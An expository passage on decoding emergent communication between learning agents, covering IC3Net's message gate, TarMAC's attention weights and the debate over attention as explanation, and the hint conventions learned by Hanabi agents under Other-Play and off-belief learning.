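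Singh and colleagues examined the gate in a predator-prey game on a $5 \times 5$ grid, where predators with limited vision look for a prey that cannot move. A predator loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey, then gains points each step. In the cooperative version, this gain rises with the number of predators that have arrived; in the competitive version, it falls; and in the mixed version, it stays the same. For this experiment, the prey was also a learning agent, which could send messages to the predators and earned 0.05 points per step until one of them caught it.

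The prey learned not to communicate in all three versions, though in the cooperative version it communicated at first and took longer to stop. Cooperating predators kept their gates open almost all the time, while those in the mixed version communicated less consistently. Competing predators rarely communicated, and only before they reached the prey. A larger search task in the video game StarCraft gave similar results.

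These patterns make sense given the rewards. Cooperating predators have useful information to share even before anyone finds the prey because, as *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) notes, knowing where the prey is not also helps to locate it. Among competitors, if a predator goes quiet whenever it reaches the prey, a sudden drop in the average could tell its rivals that one of them has arrived, though not where. Singh and colleagues do not test whether the rivals notice this.

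The gate shows when an agent sends a message, but not what the vector contains. An open gate is also weak evidence that the message matters unless sending is penalized, because agents otherwise have little reason to hold back useless messages. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a game in which one of five agents knows a secret that the others need. A single broadcast, which counts as four messages, is enough to share it. With IC3Net's gate on a CommNet channel, the agent that knew the secret sent about 52 of a possible 76 messages, and the agents with nothing to tell still sent about 40 each. Adding a penalty for messages reduced these numbers to 3.4 and almost zero, but it also lowered the score of the agents who needed the secret from 18.1 to 15.5 out of 20.

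The gate also does not explain IC3Net's results in the traffic junction. Singh and colleagues fixed it at 1 there, since cooperating agents nearly always benefit from talking. IC3Net's blind cars succeeded in 89.3% of episodes on the $14 \times 14$ grid, against CommNet's 54.3%, and they attribute the improvement to individual rewards. In mixed predator-prey on a $20 \times 20$ grid, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps on average and CommNet 76.5, but a version with individual rewards and a permanently open gate needed 50.2.

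*When to Communicate* reports that IC3Net took about 75 of the 80 allowed steps in a 2026 attempt to repeat the $20 \times 20$ experiment, and suggests that the original experiment relied on unreported tuning. The share of open gates also fluctuated throughout training, so a description of when these agents speak may not hold from one stage of training to the next.

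## Who attends to whom in targeted communication

A CommNet car receives the average of the other cars' vectors, so neither the car nor a researcher can tell from it who sent what. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and each receiver computes its own weights at every step. A researcher can print these weights for every pair of agents, and the paper presents them as a way to see who is communicating what to whom. The weights show whose messages a receiver weighted most heavily, but not what the messages meant, and researchers disagree about whether they show who influenced whom.

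### How the weights are computed

TarMAC's agents share parameters, and each has a recurrent memory. At every step, agent $i$ broadcasts a message with two parts, a signature $k_i$ of 16 numbers and a value $v_i$ of 32 numbers. At the next step, each receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own memory, also 16 numbers long, and compares it with every signature:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_s \exp\left(q_j \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

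The dot product $q_j \cdot k_i$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when query and signature match. Dividing by the square root of the signature's length $d_k$ stops long lists from producing extreme scores. The rest of the first formula is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The receiver then feeds the weighted sum $c_j$ into its memory together with its new observation. The sum includes the receiver's own message, so an agent can attend to itself. Das and colleagues found that this improved performance.

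In an invented example, four agents are looking for coloured objects. Each signature has four numbers, which stand for red, green, blue and nothing, and each value is the sender's position. Agent 4 wants blue, so its query is $(0, 0, 4, 0)$.

| Sender | Standing on | Signature | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.017 | (5, 40) |
| 2 | Blue | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 0.948 | (30, 10) |
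| 3 | Green | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 | (12, 8) |
| 4 (the receiver) | Nothing | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.017 | (45, 45) |

Agent 2's score is $4 \times 2 / \sqrt{4} = 4$. Since $e^4$ is 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, its weight is $54.6 / 57.6 = 0.948$. Agent 4 receives (29.5, 11.1), which is close to agent 2's position on blue. A plain average would have given it (23.0, 25.8), where there is no agent. An agent with the query $(0, 4, 0, 0)$ would receive (12.8, 9.2) from the same four broadcasts, which is close to the agent on green. Shortening agent 4's query to $(0, 0, 2, 0)$ would reduce agent 2's weight to 0.71.

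The coordinates of a learned signature have no fixed meaning. Adding the same vector to every signature shifts all of a receiver's scores equally, so the attention weights don't change. Multiplying every signature by an invertible matrix also leaves the weights unchanged if the queries are transformed to compensate. Clustering the signatures alone, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues clustered CommNet's vectors, therefore leaves out the queries, which are the other half of the addressing code.

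Agents can also exchange messages more than once before they act. After the first round, each agent updates its memory to

$$h'_j = \tanh\left(W\,[c_j \,\|\, h_j]\right)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $\|$ joins two lists end to end and $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. From $h'_j$ the agent computes a new signature, value and query, and the exchange repeats.

### An episode in SHAPES

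SHAPES was originally a set of images of coloured shapes for testing whether programs could answer questions about pictures. Das and colleagues used the images as environments for agents to move through. Each agent sees its own coordinates and a 5 × 5 patch around it, and can move in four directions or stay put. The team's reward at each step is the share of agents that are on their goals. In the hardest version, four agents search a 50 × 50 image. Agents 1 and 2 have to find red, agent 3 green and agent 4 blue.

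Das and colleagues illustrate the learned attention with one episode.

| Step | What has happened | Who attends to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agent 4 was on red one step earlier, and agent 3 has found green | 1 and 2 attend to 4, and 3 attends to itself |
| 6 | Agent 2 passes over blue | 4 attends to 2 |
| 8 | Agent 1 finds red | 1 and 2 attend to 1 |
| 21 | All four are on their goals | Each attends mainly to itself |

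In their explanation, as in the invented example, the signature carries the colour under the sender, the query carries the receiver's goal, and the value carries the sender's coordinates. They write that agent 2's signature "likely" encodes the colour the agent sees, but report no test of this.

The last row of the table suggests that signatures depend on more than colour. At step 21, agents 1 and 2 are both on red. If a signature depended only on colour, theirs would be identical, and any receiver would give them equal weight. Yet each attends mainly to itself, so their signatures must differ. They might include position, for example, although Das and colleagues say that putting coordinates in a signature would be futile.

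Agent 4 reaches blue by step 21, which fits the idea that agent 2 sent it the location. But agents often find their goals without help. Even teams with no communication succeed in 69.1% of episodes in this setting, as the table below shows. In the "no attention" teams, every agent receives the same plain average of all messages. The ± figures are standard errors over five training runs.

| Task for four agents | No communication | No attention | TarMAC |
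|---|---|---|---|
| All find red, 30 × 30 | 95.3 ± 2.8% | 99.7 ± 0.8% | 99.8 ± 0.9% |
| All find red, 50 × 50 | 83.6 ± 3.3% | 89.5 ± 1.4% | 89.5 ± 1.7% |
| Find red, red, green and blue, 50 × 50 | 69.1 ± 4.6% | 82.4 ± 2.1% | 85.8 ± 2.5% |

When all four agents want red, attention makes no difference, presumably because they all need the same information and one shared vector is enough. When the agents have different goals, attention adds 3.4 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Communication adds much more, 13.3 points even without attention.

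Das and colleagues also tested four agents that had to find a fireplace in House3D, a simulator of furnished houses. TarMAC teams succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% without attention and 62.1% without communication. They took 82.5 steps on average, compared with 101.3 and 186.5 respectively. Attention seems to have helped here even though all four agents had the same goal, so a shared goal doesn't always make attention redundant.

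### Weights at the traffic junction

TarMAC's best-known result comes from a harder version of CommNet's traffic junction, with four connected junctions on an 18 × 18 grid and up to 20 cars.

| Team | Easy junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 84.9 ± 4.3% | 74.1 ± 3.9% |
| CommNet | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 78.9 ± 3.4% |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 84.6 ± 3.2% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 97.1 ± 1.6% |

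Most of TarMAC's improvement over CommNet on the hard junction comes from the second round of messages, which adds 12.5 points. One-round TarMAC beats CommNet by only 5.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.7, and the two designs differ in more than attention.

The result on the easy junction has not held up well. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, trained one-round TarMAC on an easy junction with the same grid size, car limit and arrival rate. It succeeded in 79.4% of episodes, a lower rate than cars without communication achieved in the original experiment. Success rose to 97.6% when they added training terms that favoured compact messages and discouraged agents from sending similar ones. TarMAC's performance therefore depends a good deal on how it is trained, and its attention patterns may too.

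To interpret the hard-junction team, Das and colleagues mapped where cars braked and where the most-attended cars were. Cars tended to brake just before entering a junction. They attended most to cars in the inner part of the grid, which had crossed one junction and not yet reached the next. This makes sense because those cars are about to meet traffic again. But the map doesn't decode the values those cars sent or show whether the messages caused anyone to brake. On the scale used for the other systems, a car's location is a label that correlates with the attention weights.

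Das and colleagues also compared the number of cars that received a weight above 0.1 with the number of cars on the road. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two numbers always rose and fell together. It rose to 0.53 when they used the number of cars on the road three steps earlier. They attribute the increase to the time it takes for information about a change to spread. They conclude that TarMAC adapts to the size of the team.

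This correlation is weak evidence of targeting. The paper does not specify whether the count includes self-attention. If it does, and every car attended only to itself, the count would always equal the number of cars, and the correlation would be 1 without any communication. The count also depends on the threshold. With equal weights, all cars would count if there were eight (0.125 each), but none would if there were twelve (0.083 each).

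Das and colleagues also found that shrinking the value from 64 numbers to one hardly reduced success on the hard junction. They suggest that a single real number can be divided finely enough to cover everything the cars need to tell each other. This result is more promising for decoding the messages, because a researcher could plot that number against the sender's position and route, which would be much easier than reading a two-dimensional picture of 50-number vectors.

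Reducing the value to one number would still not make the protocol simple, because the 16-number signature also helps determine what each receiver gets. The weighted sum also mixes information from different senders, as CommNet's average does.

### What a weight measures

A sender with a large weight can still contribute little, because the weight multiplies a value that may be small. Suppose a receiver gives weight 0.8 to sender A, whose value is 0.1, and weight 0.2 to sender B, whose value is 2.0. A contributes 0.08 to the sum and B contributes 0.40, five times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for language models, cites work by Kobayashi and colleagues that corrects for this by taking the size of the vectors into account.

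Size is also only part of the answer, because an experimenter can remove a message in more than one way. The experimenter can set A's value to zero and keep the weights, or remove A altogether so that the softmax redistributes A's weight among the remaining senders.

| Change | Receiver gets | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | |
| A's value set to zero | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| B's value set to zero | 0.08 | −0.40 |
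| A removed | 2.00 | +1.52 |
| B removed | 0.10 | −0.38 |

B matters more by the first method and A by the second. In general, removing sender $i$ shifts the sum by

$$\frac{\alpha_i\,(c - v_i)}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

so removing a message that equals the current sum changes nothing, however large its weight. Neither method is wrong. Removal shows what would happen if the sender were absent, and zeroing shows what would happen if it sent a zero, which may have a meaning of its own, like the silence of CommNet's cars. "How much did this sender matter?" has no answer until someone specifies what would have happened instead.

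The weights also have to add up to 1, so a receiver must give weight to some message even when none is useful. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) plots the weights of one agent in a team of five. When that agent was out of contact with everyone, it gave all the others exactly equal weight. Later, with two agents in range, it also gave a fairly large weight to another that was not connected to it. Self-attention in SHAPES may be a similar case. An agent that has reached its goal only has to stay there, so it may give weight to its own message just because doing so is harmless.

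Softmax weights can become very small but never reach zero. Das and colleagues point out that this makes TarMAC a poor fit for competition, because every agent always leaks a little of its state to its rivals. They therefore combined it with IC3Net, whose gate can block a message completely. In predator-prey on a 20 × 20 grid, the combination needed 41.7 steps on average, or 35.6 with two rounds of communication, compared with 52.4 for IC3Net alone. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination through Connectivity-driven Communication* (Pesce and Montana, 2020) replaces softmax with a simulation of how heat would spread through the network of agents, and a pair's weight can be exactly zero. Unlike a small softmax weight, a zero weight shows that a message had no direct effect at that step.

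### The dispute over attention as explanation

Natural language processing researchers had the same argument about attention to words. Many of their networks read a text word by word, use attention weights to combine the resulting vectors into one, and compute an answer from it. Papers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text to show which words had produced the answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the maps could be trusted to show this.

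Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when they left the word out. With recurrent networks, the agreement was modest. The rank correlation with the gradient averaged 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey. They then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and looked for different attention weights that gave the same output. In one negative review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output was just as negative. They concluded that heat maps of attention weights should not be presented as explanations.

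Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights separately for each text, either by shuffling them or by using an automated search to find others, and had not shown that any trained network would produce the replacements. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

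Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. If it does just as well, there is nothing for the weights to explain, or as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the newsgroup posts, the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learning the weights helped there.

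They also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. On some of the diabetes records, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

For the other two tests, they trained whole networks to give the same answers as the original with different weights, then checked whether those weights were useful elsewhere. The imitations matched the original's accuracy, so very different weights can lead to the same answers. But the imitations' weights usually worked poorly in a simpler network that looked at each word on its own. On film reviews, this simpler network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitation's.

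Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the other side's findings that the correlations are weak and that alternative weights exist. They distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to people, from a *faithful* one, which describes what the network actually computed. The explanation of the SHAPES episode is plausible, but decoding a protocol requires a faithful one, because the decoded rule has to predict what the agents will do when a message changes.

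Later work has mostly looked for better measures. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words one after another until the network's answer changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient predicted the important words better than the weight alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a review arguing that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

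One of Jain and Wallace's findings is directly relevant to TarMAC. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This is probably because a recurrent network's vector for "waste" already contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on those words too.

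TarMAC's agents are in the same position as those words, because each computes its value from a memory that already includes information from the others' messages. If agent 2 attends to agent 3 in the first round, and agent 1 attends to agent 2 in the second, the information that reaches agent 1 may come from agent 3. Someone looking only at the second-round weights would attribute it to agent 2. The two-round team that did so well on the hard junction is therefore harder to interpret from its weights than the one-round team.

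The equal-weights test also applies to teams, as in the "no attention" column for SHAPES. TarMAC fails the test when all the agents seek red, so its attention patterns in that task don't help explain its success. The result is inconclusive when the agents have different goals.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, ran the test on four predators that could not see each other and had to corner prey in groups of at least two. Equal weights hurt teams with discrete messages much more than teams with continuous ones. One possible reason is that a continuous sender can make up for a small weight by sending larger numbers. Another is specific to their design, which also feeds the attention weights into each agent's action network. Those weights are real numbers that depend on what the other agents see, so they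 can carry information that the discrete symbols leave out. Equal weights shut off this second channel, which a researcher who tabulated only the symbols would have missed.

### Tests on teams of agents

Researchers still often interpret attention in teams by inspecting attention patterns. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) uses attention maps from the end of training to describe how different sets of weights appear to help coordinate agents' choices. *HyLaT* (2026), which studies language-model agents that exchange both text and internal vectors, finds that agents attend strongly to each other's vectors but acknowledges that such patterns are not causal explanations.

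In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) measured how well attention weights explain a team's behaviour. They trained teams of three, four and five simulated robots on three tasks: reaching separate goals without collisions, passing through a narrow gap in formation, and finding a hidden landmark. The robots could not sense each other, so they had to communicate. An explanation gives each link between two robots a strength. It scores well if the robots' outputs change little when only the links it highlights remain, and change a lot when those links are removed.

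On this combined score, the attention weights ranked second of three methods, behind GNNExplainer, which searches after training for the link strengths that best preserve the network's output. The two were nearly tied on a separate measure, which considers only how closely the highlighted links reproduce the original output. Attention was slightly better in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and GNNExplainer in four.

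Kailas and colleagues then retrained the teams with a penalty on the entropy of the weights:

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

Entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. It is 1.39 for four agents with equal weights and 0.17 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. With the penalty, attention became the best of the three methods on both measures. The robots' performance changed little overall. Success rose from 80% to 90% in the five-robot navigation task and fell from 92% to 87% in the three-robot search.

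They also give a mathematical argument for the penalty, measuring how far the highlighted links differ from the rest by $\sum |2\alpha - 1|$ and arguing that lower entropy increases this distance. But for one receiver among $N$ agents, the sum is $N - 2$ whenever no weight exceeds one half. With four agents, equal weights and weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 both give 2, although the second set has half the entropy. The distance grows only when one sender gets more than half of the attention. The argument therefore supports attention as an explanation only when a receiver listens mostly to one agent rather than combining several.

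These results show that attention can be a fairly good guide to which links matter. They don't show what agents send over the links. A team trained with the penalty may also use a different protocol from a team trained without it.

Blocking an agent's attention to a message tests whether the message affects the agent through the attention weights. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to language models that debated a question in groups of three. It blocked an agent's attention to the peers who disagreed with it and measured how much of their influence on its answer disappeared. All of the influence disappeared in two models that rely on attention in every layer, but a fifth remained in a third model, where 24 of the 32 layers carry information forward in a recurrent state. TarMAC's agents also have a recurrent memory, though theirs carries information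 from one step to the next. A message that arrives at step 2 can therefore still affect a move at step 8, when the attention weights are for newer messages.

Replacing a message is more informative than blocking it, because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message at all. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied pairs of language models in which one passes its internal vectors to the other. In one test on school mathematics problems, the messages seemed to have almost no effect, lowering accuracy by 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. When Zhang and Emu substituted a message about a different problem, accuracy was 6.17 points lower than with no message. Receiving a message therefore lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content recovered 5.17 of them.

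*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that find paths through a maze. In trained teams, it removes one part of every message or shuffles whole messages among the agents, and compares success on the same 128 mazes. The teams depended on the part that conveys what each agent currently intends to do. The paper notes that such tests show what a trained team relies on, and that a team retrained without that part might learn to manage. The "no attention" teams in SHAPES were trained without attention, so their results can't show how much the trained TarMAC agents used their attention weights.

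Two swaps of this sort would directly test the account of the SHAPES episode. At step 6, agent 4 attends to agent 2, which is on blue. If an experimenter swapped only the signatures of agents 2 and 3, agent 4 should attend to agent 3 and head for agent 3's position. If the experimenter swapped only their values, agent 4 should keep attending to agent 2 but still head for agent 3's position. If agent 4 went to blue in both cases, it was not relying on agent 2's message to navigate, even if the attention weight on that message was large.

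## Conventions decoded from play in the card game Hanabi

DIAL's bits and TarMAC's vectors travel over channels that exist only for communication. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has no such channel, so players must communicate through moves that also change the game.

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a pile. The team loses a life when it plays a card that doesn't fit,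 and the game ends when it has lost three. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints per game, too few to reveal the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play.

Good players therefore learn more from a hint than its literal content. If both players name a colour only when the card is playable, "your second card is green" also means "play it". A shared rule of this kind is called a convention.

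Conventions can also let a hint give information about cards it doesn't touch. In the *finesse*, which experienced human players use, one player hints at a partner's red 2 before anyone has played the red 1. A third player, whose turn comes before the partner's, sees that the partner is about to play the 2 too early. The hint makes sense only if the third player has the red 1, probably as their newest card, so they play that card without a hint about it.

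### What the Bayesian Action Decoder's hints came to mean

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of inference into their agents. Both agents keep the same public belief, which gives the probability of each possible card in each position and uses only information that both have. Before each move, a shared network turns this belief into a plan $\hat\pi$, which assigns a move to every hand the acting agent might see opposite. The agent looks at its partner's actual hand $f$ and makes the assigned move $u$. The partner knows the plan too, so it can rule out every hand for which the plan assigned a different move:

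$$P(f \mid u, \hat\pi) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(f) = u]\; P(f)$$

Suppose the partner's newest card has a 25% chance of being playable, and the plan is to hint "red" if it is and to discard if it isn't. A red hint then raises that chance to 100%, even if the red card is somewhere else in the hand. (The real agents approximate this update card by card, using thousands of sampled hands.)

The method helps researchers as well as agents, because comparing the public belief before and after a move shows directly what the move conveyed. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the agents' information about hidden cards came from conventions rather than from literal hints and card counting. The agents averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. FireFlower, the best hand-written program for two players at the time, averaged 23.37.

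One convention was obvious from reading the games. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and in over 80% of cases the partner played that card next. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours this way. David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, found several more conventions by going through some of the games and public beliefs.

| Move | What it appears to tell the partner |
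|---|---|
| Red or yellow hint | The newest card is playable |
| Any hint that points to the newest card | Often, that the newest card is playable |
| Some hints that point to an older card | That card will be playable after one more card |
| Green hint that misses the newest card | Keep the newest card, possibly because it is a 5 |
| Almost any move that does not protect the newest card | The newest card is neither a 5 nor the last copy of a card the team needs |

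The last row has an exception. If the partner already has a card that both players know is safe to discard, the newest card is in no danger and failing to protect it means little.

Some of these labels have weaker support than others. Foerster and colleagues also report that the partner discarded its newest card after more than 25% of "white" and "blue" hints. But Wu found that the agents discard their newest card by default, so that rate might be no higher than after other moves. Wu's findings come from an email exchange about a few games, and the paper presents them as anecdotal.

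Wu also describes conventions that remained unclear. When a red hint touched several cards, the partner often had several to play, usually from newest to oldest. When a hint pointed directly at the newest card, the order was more often oldest to newest. The public belief showed that each hint implied a definite order, but Wu had too few cases to work out the rule. Signals for discarding older cards seemed to have a whole set of meanings that nobody had worked out. In one game, a discard implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although this information had no immediate use.

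### Why separately trained teams misread each other

Nothing in the rules makes red a better signal than blue for "play your newest card". *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) points out that the five colours can be permuted in 120 ways without changing the game. A team that uses two colours for "play", one for "keep" and two for "discard" can assign them in $5!/(2!\,1!\,2!) = 30$ ways, so two teams that independently learned these meanings would have a 1 in 30 chance of agreeing on the colours.

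In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) showed that separately trained agents can disagree about what a hint means. They had each agent play 1,000 games with a copy of itself and tabulated, for each pair of moves, how often one followed the other. The published part of the tables covers plays and discards that follow a hint. One agent hinted the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play the second card".

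These tables are a quick way to find candidate conventions, but they average over every situation in which a hint occurs. They can therefore hide a change in a hint's meaning during play, as pooling the two rounds did in the parcel game. A frequent reply might also be one the partner would have made without the hint.

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, measures how much the disagreements lower scores. The agents in the table below all use SAD (simplified action decoder), a form of Q-learning in which partners also see the move an agent would have made if it had not been exploring. Some were also trained to predict which of their own cards were playable or safe to discard.

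| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 in self-play, so a decoder can infer almost nothing from the score about which conventions a team uses. Cross-play can show that conventions differ, but it can't identify them. The drop in score from self-play to cross-play also depends on how the runs differ. The agents in the table had different network designs as well as different random starting points. A self-play agent that Hu and colleagues chose because it did well in cross-play averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their starting points.

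Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, trains each agent to play well with a randomly relabelled partner:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected score and $\phi$ is a random permutation of the colours. Each agent sees the colours shuffled differently in every training game. A sender's "red" may reach the receiver as "blue", so the agents can't give red a meaning that the other colours don't have.

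In one simple example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play teams settle on one of the nine, but two separately trained players match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Players trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

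In Hanabi, Other-Play removes conventions that depend on particular colours, but other conventions remain to be decoded. The Other-Play agent with the best cross-play score used colour hints mostly to tell its partner to save a card, or to prepare for a rank hint. Its worst partner used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are shuffled. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) trains agents with a different set of relabellings, which preserve the expected score of the best self-play strategies. These may rule out some conventions that colour shuffling leaves in place.

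### Conventions that grow from literal meaning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls what a move can mean without using the game's symmetries. At level 1, an agent interprets every past move as if a random player had made it, but plans as if future moves will be sensible. A random player has no reason to choose one hint over another, so the agent learns only the hint's literal content.

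In one example game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Self-play teams use the light as a code and earn 10, but separately trained partners lose 10 about half the time because they chose opposite codes. Level-1 agents give up the 5 points to let Bob look, and earn 5 with any partner. Their play contains no code to decode, because Bob sees the animal himself.

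Hu and colleagues proved that this kind of training has a unique solution. Because beliefs about the past are fixed and agents divide their probability evenly between equally good moves, the last turn has only one best policy. That policy determines the best policy for the second-to-last turn, and so on back to the first. Level-2 agents interpret past moves as if level-1 agents had made them, level-3 agents interpret them as if level-2 agents had, and conventions gradually return.

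| Agents | With themselves | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that mostly uses rank hints to mark playable cards. If the red pile is at 2 and the partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3". Color Bot, which received an extra reward for colour hints early in training, would hint "red". Other-Play allows both conventions because ranks and colours have different roles in the game, and shuffling the colours never swaps a colour for a rank.

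To check that level 1 relied on literal information, Hu and colleagues measured how much agents knew about the cards they played. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of them. They knew only the rank of roughly another 28%, but inspection showed that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

A level-1 agent hints colour or rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave its partner with a card known to be playable. Level-2 agents learn this habit as part of their beliefs, so the choice between colour and rank becomes informative. Someone decoding a higher-level convention can therefore look for the reason for it in the level below, which isn't possible with a self-play code that arose by chance.

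### Measuring conventions and blocking them

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) identifies the main convention at the higher levels. It calculates the exact probability that each played card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. For example, if the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them are playable, the probability of failure is 62.5%. If agents who play such cards fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

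Over many games, the gap provably tends to zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. In off-belief learning, the gap rose from 1.57 points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. Pairs of human players on a website with a published convention system reached 26.2. A positive gap doesn't prove that the receiver understands a convention, because a simple program that always plays the hinted card can also produce one if its partner hints playable cards.

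*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) then breaks the gap down by situation. At level 5, 40.4% of plays came immediately after the partner had hinted the card's colour. Their literal risk was 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed, and these plays account for 75.1% of the gap. The main rule is therefore that a colour hint marks a card as playable. This fits the earlier finding that scores with Color Bot rose at every level.

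Level-5 agents hardly ever used anything like the finesse, but human players sometimes played an unhinted card right after a colour hint to another card. Judged only by the literal information in the hints, these plays had a 69.6% risk of failing, but 5.7% failed. Foerster and colleagues' agents did something similar whenever they responded to a red hint to an old card by playing their newest one, so learned agents can acquire conventions of this type. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may prevent such conventions because it starts from the information a hint gives about the cards it touches.

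They also tested the colour-hint rule by blocking certain plays. When they stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays came a turn later. When they banned plays of cards known only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points. The agents depended more on the information in colour hints than on acting on it at once.

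Smaller blocks were harder to interpret. Fukushima and Puphal blocked, one at a time, the eight narrower types of play that contributed most to the gap. The losses added up to 0.77 points, and most of the largest single loss came from disruption that equally frequent random blocks also caused. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points. Blocking one type at a time can therefore make a convention look unimportant, as can deleting overlapping messages one at a time.

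These experiments block a receiver's response without changing the message. To test the red-hint label directly, an experimenter could give the partner a hand with one older red card, one older white card and a newest card of a third colour. The experimenter could then replace the sender's "red" hint with an equally true "white" hint and see whether the partner stops playing its newest card.

By the standards applied to the other systems, researchers have only partly decoded Hanabi conventions. They have labeled some moves and have good evidence about how partners respond to a few of them. A two-player game begins with about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands, so a table of every history is infeasible, and none of these researchers wrote down rules that could replace a trained agent and earn its score.

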